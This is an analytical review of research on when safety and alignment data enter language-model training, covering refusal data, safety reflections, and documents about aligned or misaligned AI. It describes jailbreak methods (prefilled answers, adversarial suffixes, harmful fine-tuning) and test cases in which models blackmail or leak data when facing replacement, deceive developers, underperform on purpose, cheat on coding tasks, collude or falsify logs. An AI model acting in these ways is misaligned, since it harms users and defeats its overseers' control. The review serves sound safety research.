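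Chance may also account for some of the differences. Sam and colleagues drew answers from each model five times with ordinary sampling. The spread in their graphs appears to come from that, so it would not include variation between pretraining runs with different random seeds. That variation was very large for the backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied, though it may be smaller for ordinary refusals. Each of Sam and colleagues' runs took about 5,000 GPU-hours (32 GPUs for six or seven days), so repeating all four starts several times would be expensive.

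Even starting safety data 60% of the way through pretraining leaves 240 billion tokens for it, more than twice the size of Olmo 3's midtraining. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a developer could wait until the last few per cent of training. Its safety data was also mostly about harmful requests rather than how AI systems behave.

### Do the explanations fit?

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge before it sees safety data. Safety data that comes too early might interfere with this learning or teach the model only shallow rules. This is a weaker version of the readiness mechanism. The safe text at the beginning could give the model general knowledge, but it was unlikely to teach much about the hazardous subjects.

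The capability scores show no sign of interference, but they measure the finished model, so they could miss a temporary problem early in training. Readiness should also help most with unfamiliar requests, but under ordinary sampling the start time made no noticeable difference to how well the adversarial suffixes worked. Suffixes are an imperfect test of this, because they add strange characters to a request without describing its subject in a new way. A better test would use harmful requests unlike anything in the safety data.

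For SafeBeam, they suggest that starting early gives the model more time to learn a reliable association between the tag and harmful text, and the linear probes support this. But more time here means more repetitions, so this explanation is largely about the amount of data. It also doesn't explain the results with adversarial suffixes. The 0% model should have had the most reliable association, yet with SafeBeam it was easier to jailbreak than the 20% and 60% models.

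Starting safety data at 0% of pretraining seems a reasonable default for a developer who can include it throughout. The evidence for waiting comes from one set of models, and the best delay depends on the test. Starting at 20% is a plausible alternative for models that will use ordinary sampling, and it requires less safety data.

### Can safe text still teach harmful answers?

A delayed start makes sense only if the safe text before it is harmless. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that a model can learn harmful behaviour even from safe text. They tested this in an artificial medical world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 possible outcomes, some of them dangerous. In this world, it is acceptable to state that a drug causes heart failure, since a patient may need the warning, but it is harmful to name a drug in reply to someone who wants to cause heart failure.

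They trained models of 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens and taught them to refuse the harmful questions. They then attacked the models in two ways, by supplying the first word or marker of the answer and by fine-tuning on harmless examples.

| Pretraining data | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
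| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered data contained no text that reasoned from a dangerous outcome back to its cause. The models had learned to reason from outcome to cause using safe outcomes, and then applied this skill to the side effects they knew about. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome reduced the success of both attacks to nearly zero, but it also lowered accuracy on permitted questions from about 73% to 54%.

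This offers one reason why safe text alone gives poor protection, but it doesn't explain why safe text did worse than the original corpus in the experiments by Maini and colleagues. Filtering is also unusually hard in the artificial world, because every harmful answer is a permitted fact in reverse.

### Safety reflections

The method in the last row of the table, which Li and colleagues presented at ICML, inserts safety verdicts into the pretraining text. They split each document into segments of about 100 words and add a short verdict after each one, in which a small classifier labels the segment as safe or as unsafe in a particular way. If the segment is unsafe, they also add an end-of-text marker after the verdict, which is meant to teach the model to stop there when it writes. The rest of the document still follows the marker in the training data. Fine-tuning uses answers in the same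 format.

Each reflection is a judgment of the text just before it, whereas the tags may appear before or after the harmful part of a passage. The model can therefore check its own answer as it writes, without SafeBeam. Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and compared using reflections in pretraining, post-training and both. They used two attacks, one that supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and one that used adversarial suffixes.

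| Where the model saw reflections | Harmful answers when the attacker starts the answer | Harmful answers with adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

**Reflections in pretraining alone did not protect the fine-tuned model.** The base model trained with them completed 2.9% of harmful openings, compared with 9.9% for a model trained without them. But after ordinary fine-tuning, without reflections, they gave no benefit against either attack. The strength of the fine-tuning may partly explain this. Its learning rate was as high as the peak rate in pretraining and 25 times the rate that Sam and colleagues used for instruction tuning, though its batches were much larger than theirs.

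Reflections in pretraining helped when fine-tuning also included them. The model recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% when only post-training included reflections. It was also less likely to stop checking itself when an attacker fine-tuned it on harmful examples. A pretraining effect that seems to have disappeared may therefore still be useful if post-training uses it. However, the models with reflections in both stages also saw far more of them, which may explain some of the improvement.

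The main comparison with rewriting outside the artificial world is less controlled. When the attacker started the answer, the model that Maini and colleagues released gave harmful answers in 60.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the model trained with reflections in both stages. But the released model had seen six times as many pretraining tokens and had different post-training. Much of the advantage of reflections came from post-training, as the table shows.

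The protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model, because someone who downloads the weights could leave out two measures used in the tests of fine-tuning attacks. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own examples into the attacker's data and made every answer begin with the marker that opens a reflection. Without these measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.8% after training on mathematics, and from 7% to 79.5% after training on harmful answers.

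Li and colleagues suggest that developers of larger models could add reflections only to a later part of the pretraining data, because larger models learned to classify harmful text much better from post-training alone. This could save substantial compute, since their annotation system needs about 3,200 GPU-hours for every 100 billion tokens, or about 190,000 GPU-hours for all of Olmo 3's pretraining data. But every model they pretrained with reflections had them throughout, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain with a later start.

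## Can documents about AI behaviour be left to the last phase?

Sam and colleagues did not test whether safety data could wait until after ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues tested much later starts, the latest in the final 0.2% of the base model's training. Their documents are about AI systems deciding whether to deceive their developers, gather power or resist shutdown, rather than about harmful requests from people.

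### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Much writing about AI describes it going wrong, from science fiction to technical papers on deceptive models. A base model learns from this text how an AI tends to behave, just as it learns how a judge or a pirate tends to behave. When a prompt later describes the model as an AI assistant, it may behave like the AIs in that text. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner. If the hypothesis is right, text about well-behaved AI systems should have the opposite effect.

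They use the term "alignment prior" for how likely the base model is to behave in aligned or misaligned ways when a prompt puts it in a particular role, such as that of an AI assistant.

Misalignment could also arise without imitation. In the online discussion of the work, one commenter objected that an AI with almost any goal could pursue it better with more power, whatever it had read about other AIs. This kind of misalignment might appear only once a system had a real chance of taking over, and the documents might merely hide its early signs. The authors agreed that this is a separate and serious risk. They replied that removing the text would help researchers distinguish it from imitation, because a model that seeks power without having read about power-seeking AIs is probably not imitating them.

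### The scenarios and the documents

Tice and colleagues measured the prior with 4,174 short scenarios written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude based 2,671 of them on articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI risk, and the other 1,503 on an AI safety textbook. Each scenario offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that would be useful for many goals. In one, the model being tested is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The researchers presented each scenario in eight ways, using four layouts with the options in both orders, and averaged the results.

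For each article scenario, other language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. On average, 2,815 documents per scenario showed the AI choosing the aligned action and 2,780 the misaligned one. The full set contains almost 15 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens, in forms such as research papers, news articles, lectures and film summaries. The models had to explain why the AI made its choice and rejected the alternative, without repeating the wording of either option. The researchers produced no documents for the textbook scenarios, to test whether the effect extended to new scenarios.

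They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test format.

One model had no added documents. For a second model, the researchers removed nearly all discussion of AI with a keyword list that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and they filled the gap with repeats of other text. In two more models, aligned or misaligned documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both phases.

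### What the base models learned

On the article scenarios, the base model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained on filtered data, 51% for the model trained with misaligned documents and 9% for the model trained with aligned ones. On the textbook scenarios, aligned documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the right answers to particular questions. Misaligned documents made no difference to the rate on the textbook scenarios.

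Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% shows a weak preference for the aligned action. This model was the most likely to choose an option because of its position. Averaging over both orders of the options pushes such answers towards 50%, which may account for some of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models.

The filter's effect is also hard to attribute to the removal of negative stories about AI, because the filter removed neutral and positive writing about AI too. Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all discussion of misaligned AI, even if that meant removing much harmless text. One document it removed was a news report on military ethics that mentioned a robot for finding land mines. On a personality test, the filtered model's answers stayed close to chance, which Tice and colleagues interpret as a poor grasp of how an AI system behaves. The filtered model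 may have chosen fewer misaligned actions partly because it treated the AI in the scenario like any other character.

Adding aligned documents had a much larger effect than filtering and is easier, but the kind of document matters. In a separate test on filtered data, the researchers tried two sets of fiction in midtraining. One consisted of well-known novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The other consisted of stories about a virtuous character identified only by a new special token. Both sets did much worse than the scenario documents. The researchers suggest two possible reasons: stories are mostly plot and scenery, and the scenario documents may have done well because they resemble the test.

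### Throughout, in midtraining or at the very end

To study timing, Tice and colleagues compared three groups of models. The first received the documents throughout training, with about 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. The second received only the 500 million in midtraining. The third finished midtraining without the documents and then had a billion tokens of continued pretraining, split evenly between the same 500 million tokens of documents and repeated midtraining data.

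Every model then had the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's recipe without reinforcement learning. This was two passes over 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The table shows misalignment rates for every condition. The post-training results are for models with no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

| Data | Documents added | Document tokens | Base, articles | Base, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
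|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0 | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Filtered | None | 0 | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary | Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary | Aligned, midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary | Aligned, final stage | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Filtered | Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
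| Filtered | Aligned, midtraining | 0.5 billion | 2.3% | 0.8% | 20.4% | 16.1% |
| Filtered | Aligned, final stage | 0.5 billion | 2.8% | 1.5% | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary | Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Ordinary | Misaligned, midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary | Misaligned, final stage | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |

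On ordinary data, documents that came later changed the base model more, in both directions. Of the three models given aligned documents, the one that saw them throughout was the worst before post-training and the best after it, just ahead of the one that saw them in the final stage. The one that saw them in midtraining fell well behind.

Comparing each model with the ordinary one at the same stage shows how much of the effect lasted. Including aligned documents throughout training lowered the misalignment rate by 35.5 percentage points in the base model and 21.7 after post-training, so 61% of the effect remained. When the documents were added in the final stage, 45% of a larger effect remained, and when they were added in midtraining, only 28% did. These shares depend heavily on the system prompt. With "You are an AI assistant", whose wording is closer to the base-model test, they were 81%,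 61% and 54%.

The system prompt also affected how well late documents substituted for documents throughout. These are the post-training results on the article scenarios:

| Aligned documents | No system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 13.2% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 9.3% |
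| Midtraining | 24.2% | 20.2% | 22.2% | 13.8% |
| Final stage | 15.2% | 14.4% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Across the four prompts, adding documents in the final stage gave 91% to almost 100% of the improvement from adding them throughout. On the textbook scenarios, it gave 85% to 93%. Adding them in midtraining gave 39% to 81% across both sets of scenarios. Tice and colleagues write that interventions in midtraining alone capture the majority of the benefit. That holds for most of their comparisons, but the evidence for the final stage is much stronger.

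### Dose and position

The models given documents throughout training saw 11 times as many document tokens as those given them only in the final stage, so their small lead after post-training could come from the extra tokens, the early start or both. The extra tokens should have helped, which makes it more striking that the other models came so close.

The models with documents throughout training and those with documents only in midtraining had the same midtraining data, so they differ only in the 5 billion tokens of documents added during pretraining. For the base models trained on ordinary data, these extra documents gave no advantage, with rates of 9.2% with them and 6.0% without them. After post-training, the model with the extra documents was 11 percentage points better. The filtered models show the same reversal, with a gap of about 5 points after post-training.

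Entrenchment would produce this pattern, which resembles what Feng and colleagues found with texts about music. But a larger dose could also make a tendency more durable without lowering a base-model score already close to zero. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to test either 5.5 billion tokens of documents at the end or 500 million spread over pretraining.

The comparison between midtraining and the final stage comes closer to holding the dose fixed. Both groups were trained on the same 500 million tokens. In both stages the learning rate rose to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell to zero along the same kind of curve, so it was about the same for the average document in each. But about 25 billion tokens of midtraining followed the average document in the midtraining group, compared with about half a billion tokens in the final-stage group.

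The documents were also denser in the final stage, where they made up half of the data, compared with about 1% in midtraining. The final stage lasted only about 240 steps, while midtraining lasted about 12,000. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack required more poisoned sequences when they were packed densely into batches. Here the final-stage documents had the larger effect after post-training, so either their recency outweighed the disadvantage of density or density works differently for this kind of text.

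Decay alone doesn't explain all the results. On filtered data, the two base models had almost equal misalignment rates on the article scenarios, 2.3% for midtraining and 2.8% for the final stage. After post-training, the gap was 8.5 points without a system prompt but nearly disappeared with the system prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. If decay before post-training were the main cause, the gap should already have been visible in the base models.

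The final stage also gave the models an extra billion tokens of training at a renewed learning rate, and no control model received that training without the documents. The extra training alone can't explain the main result, though, because misaligned and aligned documents had opposite effects on the models.

None of these models saw the documents early in pretraining and then trained without them until post-training. Tice and colleagues therefore show that a developer can add aligned documents late, but not that the effects of documents seen early in pretraining would have faded.

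### Why did misaligned documents seem to help?

Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout had a lower misalignment rate after post-training than the ordinary model, 26.9% against 34.9%. The difference appeared under every system prompt and on the textbook scenarios. Models given the misaligned documents in midtraining or the final stage ended about 10 points worse than the ordinary model.

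Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They cite earlier work in which pretraining on some toxic text led to safer models. A model that represents misaligned behaviour clearly might indeed be easier to steer away from it.

Their figures suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Between the base-model test and the final test, the rate fell by 24 points in the model with misaligned documents throughout, 23 in the midtraining model, 28 in the final-stage model and only 10 in the ordinary model. The wording of the test changed between the stages, so these falls don't measure the effect of post-training exactly. But if reading about misaligned behaviour makes it easier to correct in post-training, late documents seem to help as much as early ones. The model with documents throughout ended lower mainly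 because it started lower.

This model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially before post-training. The drop was visible at the first midtraining checkpoint, after about 8.4 billion tokens, even though misaligned documents still made up the same share of the model's data. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in the set-up. The models first trained on large numbers of multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so their earlier scores may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the format. That wouldn't explain why so many misaligned documents had so little effect by the end of midtraining.

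Each condition had only one model, so the result could also be an accident of that training run. It does show that knowing what the documents recommend isn't enough to predict how a finished assistant will behave, but it isn't a reason to add misaligned documents to pretraining. Young describes a follow-up from the same research group, in which documents confined a 120-billion-parameter model's misaligned behaviour to a special mode that a new token switches on.

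Every model trained on the aligned documents became more misaligned during post-training. The increase was largest when the documents were added during midtraining on ordinary data, where the misalignment rate rose from 6.0% to 24.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject between the safety examples in post-training, which mostly teach an assistant to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, and the test scenarios, which involve deception and power-seeking. Alternatively, supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens of mostly unrelated conversations may have weakened the documents' effect, though it is less clear why it would weaken it more for midtraining than for the final stage.

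### Further training after the assistant is finished

Tice and colleagues then tested whether benign fine-tuning would undo the improvement. They trained the assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates generally stayed where they had been at the end of post-training, whatever the pretraining data.

This contradicts a December 2025 post in which Tice and colleagues first reported that a shorter round of similar training pushed an earlier set of assistants back towards their base-model rates. Models with bad priors became more misaligned, and those with good priors became more aligned. This resembled the elasticity that Ji and colleagues had described and seemed a strong reason to shape the prior during pretraining. The pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mix.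 They added a note to the post saying that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

The new result is encouraging because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to erase the effect of aligned documents. But it also removes one argument for starting early. If models had returned to their base-model behaviour, developers would have had more reason to care about the prior than about the score after post-training. The test is also fairly mild, since neither the questions nor the programming tasks taught the model anything about how an AI should behave, and the multiple-choice questions had already appeared in midtraining.

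Harmful fine-tuning gave a very different result. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour to also behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned four assistants (the ordinary model, the filtered model, and the two with aligned or misaligned documents throughout) on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

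All four models became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and no pretraining mix was consistently better than the others. After training on risky financial advice, the model with aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked about ruling the world. The documents had changed the assistant's default behaviour without making it noticeably harder to corrupt. O'Brien, a co-author, has since said that he and his colleagues are looking for ways to make an assistant's character withstand post-training that accidentally favours misaligned behaviour.

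Documents with a different purpose may work better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used documents in the style of pretraining text to remove emergent misalignment from models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. The documents broke the link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour in general. They targeted the specific inference that made the misalignment spread, whereas the documents of Tice and colleagues describe good conduct in many situations. It isn't known whether either kind works better early in training, since the fine-tuning on harmful advice included no models given the documents late.

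### What it costs

Testing documents is much cheaper when they are added late in training. A full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000, while the final stage uses only a billion tokens of base-model training. The documents cost about $500 per billion tokens to generate. A developer can test several mixes on the same base model before choosing one. Even fewer tokens might be enough, because most models were close to their final misalignment rates early in midtraining.

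The researchers also compared the finished assistants on seven capability benchmarks. The table shows the average and four of the individual scores for models trained on ordinary data.

| Aligned documents | Average of seven | General knowledge (MMLU) | School science (ARC Easy) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 53% | 85% | 35% | 66% |
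| Throughout | 45% | 51% | 74% | 30% | 55% |
| Midtraining | 47% | 47% | 83% | 37% | 58% |
| Final stage | 47% | 47% | 83% | 36% | 63% |

The average fell by 4 points when the documents appeared throughout training and by 2 when they appeared late. Some abilities may fall further than the averages suggest. General knowledge fell by 6 points in both models with late documents, although Tice and colleagues describe it as largely unchanged. Misaligned documents in the final stage didn't lower the average, so the drop may depend more on the subject of the text, or on chance, than on having less room for other data.

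The models that saw the documents throughout training also saw their pretraining data in a different order from the ordinary model. The models that saw the documents only late, after pretraining on ordinary data, started from the ordinary model's pretraining checkpoint, so they shared its data order. Some of the extra drop in performance from adding documents throughout could therefore come from the different order.

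### How strong is the case for waiting?

The two leading results, 13.2% for documents throughout and 15.2% for the final stage, are too close to rank. Their standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 points, and these cover only variation between prompt formats. Training again with a different random seed could change either result by more than that. Tice and colleagues had no budget for repeats, and they cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds. Hu and colleagues, however, found very large differences between seeds for backdoors. Repeating only the final stage and post-training would be a useful first check that takes relatively little compute.

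The 9-point gap between midtraining and the final stage is harder to dismiss, but it shrinks to about 4 points with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt. A developer should probably not treat the two stages as interchangeable, or conclude from one set of models that midtraining is the wrong stage for these documents.

It is also not entirely clear what the scenarios measure. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would, so the intended answers are obvious to a strong model. But assistants with emergent misalignment scored much worse, which suggests that the test detects real changes in behaviour. A few items are debatable. In one, the answer key counts it as aligned for an AI to use a channel without permission to help solve a safety problem.

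Choosing between two written options is still much easier than behaving well during a long task, because the model can see from the question that the situation calls for restraint. *Alignment midtraining for animals* notes that, in the Anthropic study, ordinary alignment training produced safe behaviour on chat-like prompts, but misalignment persisted on tasks in which the model acted as an agent. Tice and colleagues judged their models too weak to be tested on such tasks.

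The documents also closely resemble the test. The researchers created them from the article scenarios and held back the textbook scenarios, but the same model wrote both sets of scenarios in the same format and on overlapping themes. The documents made little difference to broader personality traits, and post-training removed most of that difference. The effect may therefore be narrow, and a broader change in character might need more documents or an earlier start.

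In the forum discussion, another commenter proposed a baseline in which the researchers would fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on the same number and kind of aligned documents, then apply the usual post-training and further fine-tuning. The commenter thought there was about a 50% chance that this would produce similar persistence, and suspected that the content of the documents mattered more than when they appeared in training. The authors replied that they planned to study how much data was needed and at which stage.

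They also gave two reasons to prefer an earlier stage even if the baseline worked. Developers may want to keep the last steps of training for capabilities, which later fine-tuning often damages. A model that enters post-training with good tendencies may also be less likely to acquire a bad goal and then hide it by pretending to be aligned. Their experiments don't test either advantage.

The final-stage condition in the revised paper is close to the proposed baseline, and its result supports the commenter's suspicion. An ordinary model that saw 500 million tokens of documents after midtraining did almost as well as one that had seen 5.5 billion throughout, though the different doses make the match inexact. A more demanding baseline would teach the same lessons in post-training, through conversations about deception, oversight and power. If those conversations worked as well as the documents,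 developers wouldn't need the documents in pretraining or midtraining. The post-training in these experiments included little on those subjects, so the documents may look more useful than they would alongside better post-training.

A comparison with released models supports the same conclusion. On the article scenarios, without a system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, the same rate as the model with aligned documents in the final stage. Its predecessor, Olmo 2, chose it 7.7% of the time with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, slightly less often than any of the models trained on ordinary data. The comparison shows that a model can reach these low rates without this set of documents, but not what caused them, because the Olmo models had far more pretraining and differ in many other ways.

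The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily to improve reasoning and agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that Tice and colleagues did not investigate the effects on frontier models, after reasoning-focused post-training, or in realistic agentic settings. Geodesic Research, the lab behind Tice and colleagues' paper, now thinks that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment, and that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through production post-training.

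## Does late placement work in larger models with heavier post-training?

In March 2026, OpenAI gave this kind of document a much harder test. Its researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses the aligned action, and a second copy on as many documents in which it chooses the misaligned action. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

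The researchers added the documents at about the same point as in Tice and colleagues' final-stage condition, which had worked almost as well as adding them throughout in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The dose was about a third smaller, and they didn't mix in any other text. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect. The finished models did about equally well on difficult science questions and competitive programming, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in behaviour.

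### From written choices to agentic tasks

On the multiple-choice scenarios that the documents were based on, the model trained on aligned documents chose the aligned action most often of the three, and the model trained on misaligned documents chose it least often, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios. All three models also chose the aligned action far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models did, so there was less room for the documents to make a difference.

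The order did not hold across seven chat tests, which covered, among other things, deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's written rules, and blackmail by a model that faces replacement. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult tradeoffs in areas such as health and law. Both did at least as well as the model trained without these documents on every test. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whichever action the AI in the text chooses.

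The agentic tests measured whether models would secretly break rules, underperform on purpose, or cheat on coding problems with no honest solution. Averaged over these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained with aligned documents was the best of the three at avoiding colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but the worst on a task about checking long documents.

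OpenAI's researchers conclude that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear during reasoning training, but their multiple-choice results don't entirely fit this conclusion. During reinforcement learning, the aligned-document model and the model without documents kept roughly constant scores. The misaligned-document model's score rose and then fell, so its gap with the other two seems to have narrowed and then widened.

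The documents may never have generalised to the chat and agentic tests. If reading about an AI that reports a vulnerability didn't change how the model handled a long coding task, there was no effect for reinforcement learning to erase. On every chat test except blackmail, the models became more aligned during reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning contained no safety material. This change was larger than any difference between the documents' effects.

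OpenAI's researchers call the results preliminary. They trained one model per condition on one kind of document, and they note that 340 million tokens may have been too few. They suggest that adding documents before midtraining might make their effects last better through reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this.

### Documents that explain the principles

Some developers write a model spec or constitution, which describes how their model should behave and why, and then fine-tune the model on example conversations that follow it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue that such examples often fit several different principles, so the model may learn the wrong one. They add a stage between pretraining and this fine-tuning that trains the model on varied synthetic documents discussing the spec. These documents are meant to determine which principle the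 model learns from the examples.

They illustrate this with a model that prefers cream cheese to Brie, which might value affordable things or American things, or might have no preference beyond cheese. They wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences differently, and trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on documents about each. Then they fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy with the affordability spec came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American political positions. The effect held over four training seeds and was weaker in models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations.

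The safety experiment used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, but the test put the model in charge of a company's email. The model discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
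| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. The OpenAI models had no alignment examples after their documents, so the documents' weak effect there is less surprising if documents work mainly by shaping what models learn from later examples.

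The advantage shrank when there were many good examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents let the models reach a given score with 10 to 60 times fewer examples. With the most examples, Qwen3 did about as well with reasoning examples alone, since both versions were close to zero misalignment. The researchers say the method may add little after heavy reasoning training, though the test had become too easy to show whether it does.

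The content of the spec also mattered. After training on a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. The blog post on this work reports results only for documents placed directly before alignment fine-tuning, so it gives no evidence about placing them earlier in pretraining or after fine-tuning.

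### How few examples can override the documents

The cheese conversations never contradicted either spec, but real post-training data may contain mistakes. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when a few examples contradict the intended spec. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew.

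Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter when choosing crews. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit-maximising clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, so the documents had determined which rule each model followed, as intended.

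Then they changed 164 of the assignments (2%) so that the cheapest crew was correct and the charter's choice was wrong. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though its documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the conflicting examples. The reverse test also weakened the other model, from 92% to 46%.

This is less surprising than the token counts suggest. The other 8,028 examples didn't address which motive is right, so all the direct evidence in fine-tuning favoured profit. Still, a developer can't rely on the documents to protect a model from a small number of bad examples about the same task. Conversations might not reveal the change, because the model trained on conflicting examples still knew the charter and claimed to prefer following the rules about as often as before.

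Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. When every example followed the charter, models learned the demonstrated rules perfectly, with or without training on the documents. For two rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents showing an AI applying those two rules with documents that only described the rules. Some of the benefit of midtraining may therefore come from worked examples in the documents.

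The paper ran most conditions only once, and its invented world is much simpler than real alignment problems. It also points out that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones.

### What the reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning can reward the behaviour in the documents, ignore it or reward its opposite. The most favourable evidence comes from the first case. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in fictional test scenarios. They concluded that Claude 4 had too little safety training on agentic tasks, so it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories.

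They trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, followed by a small amount of general chat data. Their best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted the blackmail scenarios. Adding more text kept helping up to about 350 million tokens, the most they tried. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewards harmless behaviour to four versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage as the models continued to improve.

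That is an easier test than OpenAI's, because the rewards encouraged the same behavior as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

In the trading world, Baines and colleagues trained Gemma-4-26B with rewards that fitted both motives equally well. They first added the weight changes from midtraining to the released assistant. After supervised fine-tuning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points compared with a control. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments, without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. When the model could reason first, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

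Neutral reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken what a model learned earlier, since it left intact the strongest backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. But a backdoor's trigger never appears in later training, whereas a general motive is involved in every decision the model makes about the task.

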